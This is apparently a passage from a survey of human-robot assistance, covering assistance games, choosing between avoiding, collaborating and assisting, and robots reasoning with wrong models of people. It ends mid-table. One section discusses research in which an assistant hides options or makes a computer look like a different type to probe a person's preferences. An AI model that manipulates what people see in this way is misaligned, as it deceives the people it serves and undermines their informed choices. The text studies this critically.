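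The study is good evidence that an assistance game with a huge number of goals can produce an assistant that real people find useful. It is weaker evidence that this approach beats imitation in general, because the imitation assistant copied only nine games by one expert. Laidlaw and colleagues also didn't compare AssistanceZero with the full training that language models get, which includes learning from people's ratings. A robot on a ward would also face much that the game leaves out, since the assistant could see every block and everything the person did.

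### When the person can't see everything either

If the person and the robot both have a limited view, the assistance game becomes a Dec-POMDP in which only the person knows $\theta$. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) asked whether a robot with exactly the person's goals would ever have a reason to limit what the person sees. They define an action as interfering with the person's observations if the robot could have taken another action that had the same effect on the world and the same reward but told the person more.

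In one example, a person wants to install some software and is choosing from a list of versions. Only some versions will work with the person's other software. The assistant knows which ones but can't tell the person. It can only remove versions from the list. Suppose four versions are available and one will work. A person who sees the full list has a 25% chance of picking the right one. If the assistant removes the other three, the person is certain to pick it. Any optimal assistant has to remove versions in a case like this, even if the person also acts optimally.

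A person who knows that the assistant removes only versions that won't work learns more from the short list than from the full one. Removing those versions is therefore consistent with a basic result in decision theory, that extra information never hurts someone who uses it well. Emmons and colleagues prove that an assistant can always act optimally without leaving such a person less informed overall.

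Emmons and colleagues also prove that the assistant never needs to interfere if it knows nothing that the person doesn't, or if it can freely send the person any message. A ward robot could say that a box of dressings has expired, so it would have little reason to hide the box. They still expect the problem to remain in practice, because messages take time to read and people may misunderstand them.

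The assistant may also interfere to find out what the person wants. Suppose someone is choosing between two computers of the same type. The assistant can make one look like a different type to learn which type the person prefers, then use this when making later choices for them. This doesn't help if the person can simply state a preference. Many people would call the trick deceptive, even though the assistant does it for the person's benefit. Emmons and colleagues avoid the word because someone who knew the assistant's policy would still have accurate, though less certain, beliefs. That reason doesn't apply to a nurse who has just met a robot and doesn't know its policy.

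### People who plan badly

An assistant can also help people whose planning is limited, but it then has to tell a mistake from a preference. Suppose a nurse on the way to a patient walks past a trolley of dressings without taking any. Either the patient doesn't need dressings or the nurse hasn't thought ahead. The robot initially assumes a 50% chance that the patient needs them. It also assumes that 60% of nurses plan ahead, and that when a patient needs dressings, nurses who plan ahead take them 95% of the time and other nurses take them 30% of the time.

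If the robot assumed that every nurse planned ahead, seeing the nurse walk past would lower its probability that the patient needs dressings from 0.5 to 0.05. If it allows that some nurses don't plan ahead, the probability falls only to 0.24. If bringing dressings saves 6 minutes when the patient needs them and wastes 1 when they don't, the robot should bring them whenever the probability is above one in seven. It therefore helps only if it considers how the nurse plans as well as what the nurse wants. The same reasoning can make a robot overbearing, because a robot that expects enough mistakes can dismiss almost anything a person does as a mistake.

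A robot can also help by making the decision easier, as Dragan's handover robot did when it held a mug so that only the better grasp was free. Emmons and colleagues show that a noisily rational person can sometimes do better with less information. In their example, a person chooses between two settings for a computer command. The wrong one is worth 0, and the right one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. The person can learn which setting is right from a short summary, or learn both which is right and how much it is worth from the full manual. With the summary, they compare an average of 4 with 0 and, if $\beta = 1$, choose correctly 98% of the time, for an expected reward of 3.93. With the manual, they choose correctly almost every time when the right setting is worth 7, but only 73% of the time when it is worth 1. This lowers their expected reward to 3.86, so the assistant should show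 them the summary instead.

The difference is tiny, and it depends on how noisy the person's choices are. If $\beta = 0.1$, the manual is better, with an expected reward of 2.60 against 2.39 for the summary. The manual is also described as harder to read, but the formula doesn't include reading difficulty. When the summary does better in the formula, it is only because noisily rational people choose less carefully when little is at stake. Emmons and colleagues prove that for every $\beta$ there is some game in which hiding information helps, but this doesn't mean that it helps in most games.

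In a simulation, a person chose one of five products, each worth the sum of two qualities. The person could see one quality of every product, and the assistant could see the other quality of two products. The assistant could hide products but couldn't talk. When the person chose almost at random, the assistant's best policy was to hide all but one product, even though it had less information than the person. As the person became more rational, hiding too many products did more harm because it wasted what the person knew. A robot that underestimated a nurse's judgement could therefore take decisions away from someone better able to make them.

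### Does the person have a goal to help with?

Assistance games assume that the person has a goal, knows it and keeps it. Laidlaw and colleagues made sure of this by giving participants a plan of the house they were to build. The assumption may not hold for people building their own house, who might not choose the roof until they had seen the walls.

The robot can account for goal changes it doesn't cause by allowing a small chance of a switch at each step, as with the nurse at the supply shelf. The problem is harder if the robot can influence what the person wants. Suppose a nurse wants a bed moved, which is worth 10, but the robot has only a 50% chance of moving its end. By holding out a dressing pack, the robot could remind the nurse of a smaller job, worth 8, that it is sure to complete. If the robot is rewarded for whatever the nurse wants at the time, it expects 8 from distracting the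 nurse and 5 from helping with the bed. Scoring it by the nurse's original goal would avoid this, but the robot would then keep pushing the bed after the nurse had found a good reason to stop.

People may also not know what they want, though often their uncertainty is really about the world. A nurse who can't decide between two dressings may know what they want for the patient but not which dressing will achieve it. An assistance game with partial observability covers this case, and the robot can help by finding out which dressing would work. The game doesn't cover someone who has no preference until they have to choose. The robot would take an arbitrary choice as evidence of a lasting preference and might bring the same dressing for months.

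Some people want to do the job themselves. A patient relearning to dress after a stroke gains little from a robot that does up the buttons. The assistance game can represent this because the reward can depend on who acts as well as on the result, but the designers have to include such a preference in $\Theta$. In the Minecraft game, a correct block earned the same reward whoever placed it, so the assistant could not represent a person who would have enjoyed building the roof themselves.

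## Choosing between avoiding, collaborating and assisting

In most of the work described so far, the designers decided in advance whether the robot would avoid, collaborate with or assist people. The robot in the hospital corridor needs to switch between these behaviours, because the same nurse may want to get past it in the morning, move a bed with it at noon and have it fetch something in the afternoon.

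The robot can treat the choice of stance as another decision under uncertainty. It assigns a probability to each of three types of nurse: one who is passing, one who has come to move the bed with it, and one who needs help getting a supply. Each stance has a payoff for each type, and the robot picks the stance with the highest average payoff, weighted by these probabilities.

### Payoffs for the corridor

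The payoffs and probabilities in this example are invented for illustration.

| | Passing | Joint task | Needs help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Payoff if the robot avoids | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Payoff if it collaborates | −4 | 10 | 0 |
| Payoff if it assists | −6 | 2 | 8 |

If the nurse is just passing, collaborating or assisting has a negative payoff because the robot gets in the way. If the nurse has come for the bed, assisting has a small positive payoff because a robot that offers help may still take the other end of the bed, though later than it could have.

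Before the nurse does anything that reveals their intention, avoiding is the best choice, with an expected payoff of 0.6 × 4, or 2.4. A passing nurse would glance at the robot with probability 0.2, a nurse who wants a partner for the bed with probability 0.7, and one who needs help with probability 0.6. The probabilities of reaching for the supply shelf instead are 0.05, 0.1 and 0.8, in the same order.

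| What the robot sees | Passing | Joint task | Needs help | Avoid | Collaborate | Assist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 | **2.4** | 0.1 | −1.9 |
| A glance at the robot | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.23 | 1.2 | **3.3** | 0.9 |
| No glance | 0.78 | 0.12 | 0.10 | **3.1** | −1.9 | −3.7 |
| A reach for the shelf | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.69 | 0.7 | 0.7 | **4.7** |

Collaborating is the best choice after a glance, and assisting is best after a reach for the shelf. But the best stance doesn't always match the most likely type. If the probabilities were 0.5, 0.45 and 0.05, the nurse would most likely be passing, yet collaborating would be worth 2.5 and avoiding only 2.0, because moving the bed is worth so much.

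The robot can't get these payoffs from the stances themselves, because each stance has its own reward. An avoiding robot, for example, gets no reward for a moved bed. Someone has to score a late blood sample, a moved bed and an obstructed nurse on a single scale, and the hospital can do this better than the robot's manufacturer.

### The value of waiting

The robot could also pause to see whether the nurse glances at it. If $u(a, \tau)$ is the payoff of stance $a$ with type $\tau$, and $o$ is what the robot might see, the expected payoff of choosing after the pause is

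$$V = \sum_o P(o)\, \max_a \sum_\tau b(\tau \mid o)\, u(a, \tau)$$

The nurse glances with probability 0.385, in which case the robot collaborates, with an expected value of 3.30. Otherwise it avoids the nurse, with an expected value of 3.12. The average is 3.19, which is 0.79 more than the robot can expect if it chooses immediately. The robot should therefore wait if the delay reduces that average by less than 0.79.

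A reach for the shelf is stronger evidence than a glance, but waiting to see whether the nurse reaches is worth slightly less, at 0.71, because only 17.5% of nurses would reach and the robot would usually learn little. If the robot could learn the nurse's type for certain, its expected payoff would be 6.1, so no observation can be worth more than 3.7. As with asking a question, waiting for a glance is worthwhile only if it could change what the robot does. A robot already 90% sure the nurse was passing would avoid them whether or not they glanced.

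The calculation assumes that the pause doesn't change what the nurse does. But a robot that stops in the middle of a corridor may attract glances from people who would otherwise have ignored it, which would make a glance weaker evidence.

### Does a robot need separate stances?

A planner with the right reward could show all three kinds of behaviour without choosing a stance. For example, the robot's reward could be

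$$r_R = r_{\text{task}} + w\, r_H(\theta)$$

where $\theta$ covers what the nurse came for and $w$ is the weight of the nurse's interests against the robot's own task. A passing nurse loses reward when the robot is in the way, so the robot would keep clear. With another $\theta$, it would lift one end of the bed or fetch a dressing pack. "Avoiding" and "assisting" would then be labels for what the robot happened to be doing.

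Choosing from a fixed set of stances can also leave out the best action. Suppose the corridor robot could drive to the free end of the bed and stop there, clear of the nurse's path. This action is worth 3 if the nurse is passing, 4 if they have come for the bed and 1 if they need help. In each case, one of the three stances has a higher payoff. But under the starting probabilities, this action is worth 2.95 on average, more than any of the stances. A robot that picked a stance and then followed the plan for it would miss this option.

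In *Supportive Actions for Manipulation in Human-Robot Coworker Teams*, Bansal, Newbury and colleagues (2020) tested a robot arm that sometimes helped a person while doing its own task. They point out that robot arms working near people usually treat the person either as an obstacle to avoid or as a leader to assist. In their experiment, a person and a robot arm faced each other across a table, and each had to move six blocks of their own colour to their own side. A task-oriented robot moved only its own blocks. A supportive robot sometimes moved one of the person's blocks closer to them first, if the two might otherwise have reached into the same space.

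In simulation, on a layout with many such conflicts, the supportive robot reduced safety stops from 7.3 to 2.4 but lengthened the task from 15.9 to 18.6 seconds. The researchers then analysed results from 16 people working with a real arm. On the harder layout, the supportive robot made fewer safety stops and people rated it a better coworker. Neither advantage appeared on the easier layout, so people weren't simply grateful to have their blocks moved. The supportive robot took an average of 209 seconds to finish its own task, compared with 163 for the other robot. People working with the supportive robot did not finish significantly sooner, and they spent more of their time waiting for it.

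Moving the person's block is closer to avoiding than to assisting by the reward test, because the robot is still doing its own task and takes longer so that it interferes less. The experiment is therefore a good argument against defining stances by lists of permitted actions, because a robot that could avoid people only by steering its own arm would never have moved the block. It is a weaker argument against defining them by reward, although this robot followed hand-written rules and didn't maximise a reward.

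The first reason to use a menu is computing time. In *Analysis of Methods for Playing Human Robot Hide-and-Seek*, Goldhoorn, Sanfeliu and Alquézar modelled a robot that looks for a hiding person on a grid. The robot knows its own position but can't see the person behind obstacles. Computing a policy in advance took 2 hours for a map of 12 × 12 cells and more than 40 hours for one of 20 × 20. Each state combines the robot's position with the person's, so the larger map has about eight times as many states, but it took more than 20 times as long. Faster computers would shorten both times, but the time would still grow steeply with the size of the map. A planner for the corridor would also have to keep track of the nurse's type, what the nurse has noticed and the position of the bed.

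Goldhoorn and colleagues dealt with this by working at two levels. Their robot kept a detailed belief about every cell, but it planned over a few large regions, defined by their direction and distance from the robot, and replanned at every step. Limiting a robot to a few stances simplifies its behaviour in a similar way. The robot keeps a detailed belief about the nurse and uses it to choose between a few policies that the designers have prepared.

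Separate stances may also make the robot easier for people to predict. A nurse could learn three consistent behaviors, perhaps with a light showing which is active, more easily than a policy that shifts with every small change in the robot's belief. In the small parallel-play experiment, people seemed to adjust more easily to a consistently selfish or defensive robot than to an adaptive one. This advantage disappears if the robot keeps switching. In the corridor example, avoiding and collaborating have equal expected payoffs when the probabilities are 0.5 for passing, 0.4 for the joint task and 0.1 for needing help, so a robot near that point could switch stances at every step. The designers could have the robot switch only when a new stance's expected payoff exceeds the current one's by some margin. This would slightly reduce the robot's expected payoff but make its behavior steadier.

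Safety checks also have to differ between stances. An avoiding robot can keep a minimum distance from the nurse, but a robot carrying one end of a bed can't, so it needs limits on speed and force instead. Having three separate stances lets engineers test each one on its own and then test the six possible switches between them. The switches need particular care, because a robot that decides halfway through a lift that the nurse was only passing must not let go of the bed. A stance that passes all its tests can still be dangerous if the robot chooses it at the wrong time, for example by swinging a bed into the path of someone walking past. The most basic limits therefore have to hold whatever the robot infers about the nurse, and engineers could impose those limits on a single planner as well.

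Stances seem most useful as prepared policies that share one belief and that the robot compares using one overall reward. Designers can then add an in-between action, such as waiting at the free end of the bed, without deciding which stance it belongs to.

### Choosing a policy for each person

In *Anticipatory Bayesian Policy Selection for Online Adaptation of Collaborative Robots to Unknown Human Types*, Görür, Rosman and Albayrak (2019) gave a robot in a simulated factory a library of 20 policies to choose from. Each policy was the solution to a small decision model with its own assumptions about the person, such as how quickly they tire or whether they need help when they fail. They argue that the alternative, adding more kinds of human behaviour to the hidden state of one POMDP, makes it slower and less accurate.

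In the simulation, a worker inspects products on a conveyor belt and puts them in a container. The robot can wait, remind the worker by pointing, or take over. A worker who doesn't want help can gesture to the robot to stop, and each of these gestures lowers the robot's reward.

Görür and colleagues first ran every policy with 16 types of simulated worker, which combined extremes of expertise, stamina, attention and willingness to collaborate. With 50 tasks for each pairing, this came to 16,000 tasks. From these, the robot learned how each type tends to behave under each policy and how much reward each policy earns with each type. After every task with a new worker, it updates its belief about the worker's type $\tau$ by Bayes' rule. It then chooses the policy $\pi$ most likely to beat $\bar U$, the best reward that it currently expects:

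$$\pi' = \arg\max_\pi \sum_\tau b(\tau)\, P(U > \bar U \mid \tau, \pi)$$

Here $U$ is the reward from running the policy. This rule encourages the robot to try promising policies, but it ignores how bad the other outcomes are. Suppose one policy always earns 4, and another earns 5 with probability 0.6 and loses 20 with probability 0.4. The rule would choose the second, even though it loses 5 on average. That may be acceptable in a simulation, but a robot working with people would need a limit on possible losses.

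After six tasks with a new worker, the robot performed about as well as the best policy in the library. In a longer test, the worker changed every 30 tasks and nobody told the robot. Görür and colleagues compared this robot with one that always used the policy with the best overall record in training.

| Measure | Robot that selects policies | Best single policy |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 4.62 | 3.32 |
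| Warnings from workers | 31 | 75.2 |
| Successful tasks | 92% | 84% |
| Average time per task | 26.0 s | 30.4 s |

The single policy did worst with workers who were tired or inexperienced and didn't want help. They kept stopping it when it took over. With the inexperienced ones, the robot that could choose between policies switched to one that encouraged the worker and stepped in only when time was running out.

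The simulated workers varied along the same four traits that the researchers had used in training, so real people would probably be harder to classify. The method is also too slow for a corridor, because the nurse will be gone long before the robot has completed six tasks with them. All 20 policies came from models with the same reward, so strictly speaking the robot was choosing between models of the human rather than between stances. The method would also work for stances if the robot scored them all on one scale.

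### Whether the person will accept help

A nurse may need help but not want it from a robot. *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Teaming under Suboptimality with Online Bayesian Adaptation* (Natarajan, Xue and colleagues, 2024) presents a robot that estimates how willing a person is to go along with it before deciding whether to intervene. "Mixed-initiative" means either partner can take control.

Participants steered a simulated robot across a frozen lake, an 8 × 8 grid with holes and slippery cells. They identified slippery cells correctly 90% of the time in clear areas but only 40% in fog, while the robot was right 75% of the time in both. Each time a participant chose a move, the robot could carry it out, block it or replace it with a different one. The participant could then accept or oppose the robot's response.

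The robot's POMDP treats the person's compliance as hidden. In the simplest version, the robot starts with every level of compliance equally likely, and its estimate after the person has accepted $n$ of $m$ interventions is $(n+1)/(m+2)$. Suppose an accepted intervention gains the team 6 points and a refused one loses 3. The robot should then intervene only if its estimate is above one third. The estimate starts at 0.5, so the robot would intervene at first, but if the person refuses the first two interventions, the estimate falls to 0.25 and the robot should let them carry on. Natarajan and colleagues' robot used a more flexible belief of this kind and chose each action by searching ahead with simulated human responses.

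People first played with robots that each always intervened in the same way. The 29 people whose results were analysed scored highest when the robot replaced their moves, but most of them least liked the robot that did this without explaining why. They preferred a robot that blocked a move and explained why, even though explanations did not improve scores.

In a second study, 25 people played with the adaptive robot, a robot that followed fixed rules for when to intervene, and an adversarial robot that steered people into holes to make the team fail. Teams scored highest with the adaptive robot, and 68% of participants preferred it, compared with 20% who preferred the fixed-rule robot. The comparison with the fixed-rule robot is more informative, since almost any helpful robot would be more popular than an adversarial one. Natarajan and colleagues caution that the preference test had too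 few participants for much confidence, and each person played only two rounds with each robot.

Accounting for compliance would also change the corridor decision. Suppose offering help to a nurse who needs it but doesn't want it has a payoff of −6 instead of 8. After the nurse reaches for the shelf, assisting is then the best choice only if a nurse who needs help is at least 58% likely to accept it. At lower probabilities, the robot should not offer help, even though the nurse probably needs something from the shelf.

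### Steering people to where their goals show

The corridor robot that waits for a glance depends on the nurse to do something revealing. Ghose and colleagues describe a method that makes revealing behaviour more likely. They look for critical decision points, which are situations where people with different goals would do different things next. If $\bar\pi_i$ is the average behaviour of people with goal $i$, the amount of disagreement in state $s$ is

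$$M(s) = \sum_{i<j} D\big(\bar\pi_i(a_H \mid s),\, \bar\pi_j(a_H \mid s)\big)$$

where $D$ measures the difference between two probability distributions. A state is a critical decision point if $M(s)$ is above a threshold.

In the middle of the corridor, all three types of nurse walk straight on, so $M$ is zero. Suppose that between the bed and the supply room door, one type walks on, one turns to the bed and one turns to the door. If $D$ is 1 for completely different behaviour, the three pairs of types give $M = 3$. The robot could stop far enough back for the nurse to reach this spot first. In the payoff example, seeing the nurse's next step there would be worth up to 3.7 to the robot, compared with 0.79 for watching for a glance.

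The robot searches a few moves ahead and balances progress on the task against how much the person's later actions would reveal about their goal. Ghose and colleagues tested this in a simulated kitchen where a person and a robot took turns to make one of 30 meals. The robot could see everything except which meal the person had in mind. It tended to choose actions that were useful for many meals, such as fetching a spoon, and left the more distinctive ones to the person. For example, when the meal could be a parfait or oatmeal, the person next had to fetch sugar or salt.

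A meal took an average of 18.7 steps if the robot made no mistakes. The table shows how many more steps the pair needed with each method.

| Method | Extra steps |
|---|---|
| Critical decision points, taking past actions into account | 0.70 |
| Choosing actions for the information they yield | 7.02 |
| Critical decision points, ignoring past actions | 9.46 |
| Bayesian Delegation | 11.0 |

The information-seeking method, based on Sadigh and colleagues' work with drivers, often led the robot to take actions that were informative but didn't help with the meal. The weak result for Bayesian Delegation is weaker evidence about that method, because Ghose and colleagues had to adapt it to a game where the partners take turns and never share a subtask.

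The kitchen rules also made steering easier. Neither partner could wait or repeat an action, so the person would eventually run out of uninformative things to do. A nurse, by contrast, can stop to read a chart. The simulated people also never made mistakes. Two trials with a real robot arm had similar results. The method took one extra step in one trial and three in the other, compared with seven to ten for the other methods, but one of the researchers played the person.

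Ghose and colleagues also tested the method in hide-and-seek, which is partially observable because obstacles can hide the players from each other. The robot was the seeker and had to work out which of several routes the hider was following. When the hider saw the seeker, it fled, so its movements no longer showed where it had been going. The seeker therefore showed itself just long enough to drive the hider towards a critical decision point, then moved out of sight and watched which way the hider went.

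The seeker caught the hider faster than two simpler methods in all four simulated environments. With real robots, it took an average of 27 time steps. A seeker that explored at random took 39 steps longer, and one that approached the hider on sight took 24 longer. A researcher again acted as the human, steering the hider along a planned route, so it's not clear how well the method would work on someone following their own plans.

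In the kitchen, a robot that learned the meal early saved both partners time, but the hider gained nothing from being steered. A nurse could benefit like the kitchen partner or gain nothing like the hider. If the robot blocks the direct route to the supply room just to see where the nurse goes next, it delays the nurse, so its reward has to account for that delay.

### Helping before being asked

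Once a robot has decided to help, it can either offer help or wait for the person to ask. *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration* (Heron and Lau, 2026) compared these approaches using a small social robot that talked to people without a hidden human operator. Each participant had to find out who had taken a missing robot and where it was. They could identify the suspect among 24 faces only by asking the social robot yes-or-no questions. To find the location, they had to interpret technical logs. The social robot could suggest ways to read the logs but didn't know the answer.

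A reactive robot gave basic guidance, answered questions and checked in briefly after long silences. A responsive robot also offered help when the person seemed stuck or frustrated. Heron and Lau ran 29 sessions but based their main analysis on 24, because speech recognition had failed in more than 60% of the exchanges in the other five.

| Measure in the 24 sessions | Reactive | Responsive |
|---|---|---|
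| Trust experienced during the task, out of 100 | 39 | 67 |
| Trust in the robot's performance, out of 100 | 59 | 77 |
| Task accuracy | 60% | 66% |

Both differences in trust were statistically significant, but the difference in accuracy was not. After adjusting for people's existing attitudes to robots and whether they were native English speakers, Heron and Lau estimated that the responsive robot raised the two trust scores by about 15 and 13 points. When they included all 29 sessions, both estimates fell to about 7 points, and the range of plausible values included zero. They note that leaving out the failed sessions could have exaggerated the effect, because the robot's way of talking may have influenced whether a conversation broke down. Some participants who failed to turn up were replaced without fresh random assignment.

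The study also can't show which part of the responsive behaviour mattered. The responsive robot encouraged people in 36% of exchanges and used words such as "we" and "let's" in 42%, compared with 0% and 5% for the reactive one. People may have trusted it because it was friendlier, rather than because it offered help at the right moment. If so, the same manner could raise trust in a robot that had misjudged what the person needed, and a nurse who trusted such a robot might not check which dressing it had brought.

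## When the model of the person is wrong

Watching for a glance was worth 0.79 to the corridor robot because its model had the right glance rate for each type of nurse. Suppose the model instead assumes that passing nurses glance at the robot with probability 0.2, when on this ward they do so with probability 0.6, perhaps because a robot waiting in the corridor is still a novelty. The robot follows the same plan as before, collaborating after a glance and otherwise avoiding the nurse. With the payoffs from the previous section, its average result is as follows.

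| What happens | Probability | Payoff | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passing nurse glances and the robot collaborates | 0.36 | −4 | −1.44 |
| A nurse who came for the bed glances and the robot collaborates | 0.175 | 10 | 1.75 |
| A nurse who needs help glances and the robot collaborates | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |
| A passing nurse doesn't glance and the robot avoids them | 0.24 | 4 | 0.96 |
| Any other nurse doesn't glance and the robot avoids them | 0.135 | 0 | 0 |
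| Total | 1 | | 1.27 |

The robot expects to earn 3.19 but earns 1.27. It would have earned 2.4 if it had ignored glances and always avoided the nurse. A robot with the right probabilities would also earn 2.4. It would avoid the nurse with or without a glance, because a nurse who glanced would still most likely be passing. The robot earns less by acting on glances than by ignoring them once the true probability that a passing nurse glances is above about 0.36.

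The robot might notice the problem over many encounters. It expects 38.5% of nurses to glance, but 62.5% do, so after 20 nurses it will have seen about 12 glances instead of the 8 it expected. This count doesn't show what is wrong, because it would also rise if more nurses were coming for the bed. To find out, the robot has to record what the nurses did next.

### Ways for a model to be wrong

*A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics* (2026) calls a set of models misspecified if it does not contain the one that generates the data. Whether the corridor robot's error counts as misspecification depends on what else the robot considers possible. If 0.2 is its only hypothesis, no observation will change its estimate. If it gives 0.6 a starting probability of 10%, and then six of ten passing nurses glance, that probability rises to 84%. *An Information-Theoretic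 Framework for Supervised Learning* (2022) likewise finds that in linear regression, a learner with a wrong initial estimate recovers given enough data, but some error always remains if its model lacks a relevant feature.

A **wrong parameter** is thus fairly easy to repair if the robot allows for other values. A **missing goal** is harder. Suppose a nurse has come to read a noticeboard beside the supply shelf, and reading it is not on the robot's list of goals. The robot's model gives stopping to face the noticeboard a probability of 0.001 for a passing nurse, 0.0001 for one who came for the bed and 0.01 for one who needs a supply. Multiplying by the starting probabilities and dividing by the total makes the robot 71% sure that the nurse needs help, although none of its goals gave this behaviour more than a 1% chance. The low total, about 0.002, is a warning that the list may be missing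 a goal, but a robot that only applies Bayes' rule uses the total to rescale its belief and then discards it.

With a **change of goal**, the robot's list may include every goal, but the robot wrongly assumes that the nurse still has the earlier one. This happened when the nurse switched from dressings to gloves, because the robot kept counting the earlier reaches as evidence for dressings.

The robot can also be wrong about what the person could have done. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys expensive peanuts because the flashy packet is the only one they noticed. A robot that assumes they also considered a cheaper packet will conclude that they like flashy packaging and paying more. Similarly, if a cart that the robot can't see blocks the gloves at the supply shelf, a reach to the left will wrongly raise the robot's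 probability for dressings to 0.88.

In simulations, Freedman and colleagues found that this kind of error usually did not change the robot's best plan. It did the most damage when the person had options missing from the robot's model, the model included options the person didn't have, and the best option was one that only the model included. The robot could then learn the opposite of what the person wanted.

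Researchers don't yet fully know how accurate a model has to be. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, show that small, deliberately constructed errors in a human model can cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, however, the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model. The type of error matters too. In *Human irrationality* (2021), wrongly assuming that simulated people with various biases were noisily rational harmed the robot's inference far more than the biases themselves did. One short-sighted person went to a nearby reward because they couldn't see a better one further away, and the robot concluded that the nearby reward must be almost as good.

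### Measuring confidence while the person moves

If a person does something that the robot's model rules out, Freedman and colleagues say, the robot should revert to a safe baseline policy. But the noisily rational formula gives every available action some probability, so a robot that uses it needs a more gradual warning. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, obtained one from the rationality coefficient $\beta$. They treat it as a measure of how well the robot's model explains the person at the moment, whether or not the person is being rational. The robot updates its belief about $\beta$ after every movement:

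$$b'(\beta) \propto P(a_H \mid s, g, \beta)\, b(\beta)$$

Suppose the robot assumes a nurse is walking to the supply room. A step towards the door has a value of 0, a step to either side −1 and a step back −2. The robot considers two values of $\beta$: 3, with probability 0.9, and 0, with probability 0.1. With $\beta = 3$, the nurse steps towards the door 91% of the time and to each side 4.5% of the time. With $\beta = 0$, all four steps are equally likely. If the nurse takes two steps to the left, the probability of $\beta = 3$ falls from 0.9 to 0.23. The predicted chance that the next step is to the left rises from 7% to 20%, so the robot keeps a wider strip of floor clear.

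The nurse may have a good reason for stepping aside, such as a spill that the robot can't see. The robot can become more careful without knowing the reason. It also evens out its belief about $\beta$ slightly between observations, so that it can regain confidence when the nurse returns to the expected path. If the nurse could have several goals, the robot can infer the goal and $\beta$ together.

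Fisac and colleagues used these predictions to plan the flight of a small four-rotor drone. The planner rejected any point on a path where the chance of a collision was above 1%, after adding a margin for the drone's errors in following the path. It used the collision risk at the riskiest moment as its estimate for the whole flight. This is somewhat optimistic, and the researchers relied on frequent replanning to correct it.

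They recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them beside a simulated quadcopter. They compared the adaptive robot with one that always assumed $\beta = 0.05$ and one that always assumed $\beta = 10$.

| What the robot's model left out | Result |
|---|---|
| Nothing | All three robots were about equally safe and fast |
| A coffee spill in the person's path | The adaptive robot kept further away than the others and arrived sooner |
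| One of the person's three destinations | All three kept similar distances, but the adaptive robot arrived several seconds sooner |

Doubting the model didn't hurt performance when the model was right, which is encouraging. But the two fixed values are extremes, and a moderate one might have done nearly as well as the adaptive robot. The recorded people also couldn't respond to the quadcopter. This matched the method's assumption that people don't react to the robot, but it provides little evidence of how the method would perform in a corridor where they do.

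### When other people react to the robot

If a nurse moves aside for the robot, a model that leaves out the robot's influence may fail to predict the detour. Confidence in the model then falls, so the nurse's help makes the robot more cautious. *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) avoided this by applying the same idea to a leader–follower game between two cars.

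Their system is a safety monitor, which lets the automated car's planner drive until a collision might become unavoidable and then takes over. A conventional monitor works out the positions and speeds from which the car could not escape if the other driver did the worst thing physically possible. This protects the car but makes the monitor intervene far too often. Tian and colleagues' monitor guards against a smaller range of behaviour, in four steps:

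1. It observes the other driver and updates a joint belief about whether they are leading or following and about $\beta$, which can be 0.1, 1 or 20.
2. It predicts how likely each of the driver's possible movements is, given the car's own plan.
3. It drops the movements with a probability below a small threshold.
4. It computes the danger zone for the worst of the remaining movements.

If the driver fits neither role, the robot assigns more probability to low values of $\beta$ and keeps almost all of the driver's possible movements in its calculation. The danger zone then grows back to its conventional size.

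Tian and colleagues simulated 20 encounters for each combination of road and driver. One driver followed the game model, another followed it with errors, and a distracted driver held the controls constant. The override rate measures how often the monitor took control.

| Road | Driver | Override rate, conventional | Override rate, confidence-aware | Gain in the car's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
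| Roundabout | Follows the model | 23.3 | 4.7 | 27.75% |
| Roundabout | Follows it with errors | 29.8 | 7.3 | 18.26% |
| Roundabout | Distracted | 42.1 | 41.7 | 0.06% |
| Motorway | Follows the model | 28.3 | 9.2 | 24.26% |
| Motorway | Follows it with errors | 43.2 | 17.4 | 14.83% |
| Motorway | Distracted | 64.8 | 62.3 | 0.13% |

No cars collided under either monitor. Further tests at the roundabout show that the new monitor needs both the confidence estimate and the game. Without the confidence estimate, it relied on the distracted driver, and the cars collided in 25% of encounters. Without the game, it avoided collisions but took control about as often as the conventional monitor, even with a driver who was willing to make room.

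Each simulated driver behaved in one way throughout. A driver who cooperates for several seconds and then looks at a phone would be a harder test, because the monitor would have reduced its protection just before it was needed. The simulated person in *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (2026) is closer to this, becoming cautious when unsure what the robot will do and switching abruptly to an aggressive strategy when the robot has been predictable for several steps. The robot's model contains neither rule, so the robot has to track these changes with a simpler model of the person.

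Tian and colleagues also replayed 200 recorded encounters between human drivers. The new monitor flagged fewer as unsafe than the conventional one, but it still flagged some that the drivers had handled on their own.

### Planning for a forgotten part

A robot can also prepare for surprises before it meets anyone by planning for a wider range of behaviour. *Robust Robot Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration* (You, Thomas and colleagues, 2023) tests how wide that range should be with a simulated repair job. A person and a robot move around a 4 × 3 grid with a broken device in each top corner. To repair one, the person must fetch a component from a toolbox, and then both must stand at the device and repair it at the same time. The robot also has a third device to maintain alone. It can see where the person is but not whether they are carrying a component, and it doesn't know which device they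 want to repair first.

Even this small job has 2,304 states, 49 combinations of actions and 5,400 combinations of observations. The human model also depends on the robot's policy, which doesn't exist yet. You et al. avoided this dependence by assuming that the person also controlled the robot and saw everything it saw. They computed the value of each combination of actions under that assumption, gave each combination a probability using an exponential formula like the noisily rational one, and kept only the person's action. A "temperature" $T$, equivalent to $1/\beta$, set how far the modelled person could stray from the best action. The robot then solved a POMDP in which the person's preference and behaviour were hidden.

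They tested the resulting robots with 150 simulated people, generated with $T = 0.5$. They then had ten real people play eight rounds with each of three robots. The table gives the success rates with the simulated people who could prefer either device.

| What the robot planned for | Success with simulated people | Success with real people | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A partner following an agreed joint policy | 0% | – | – |
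| One fixed way of behaving for each preference | 3% | – | – |
| Only the best actions ($T = 0$) | 14% | 16% | 1.7 minutes |
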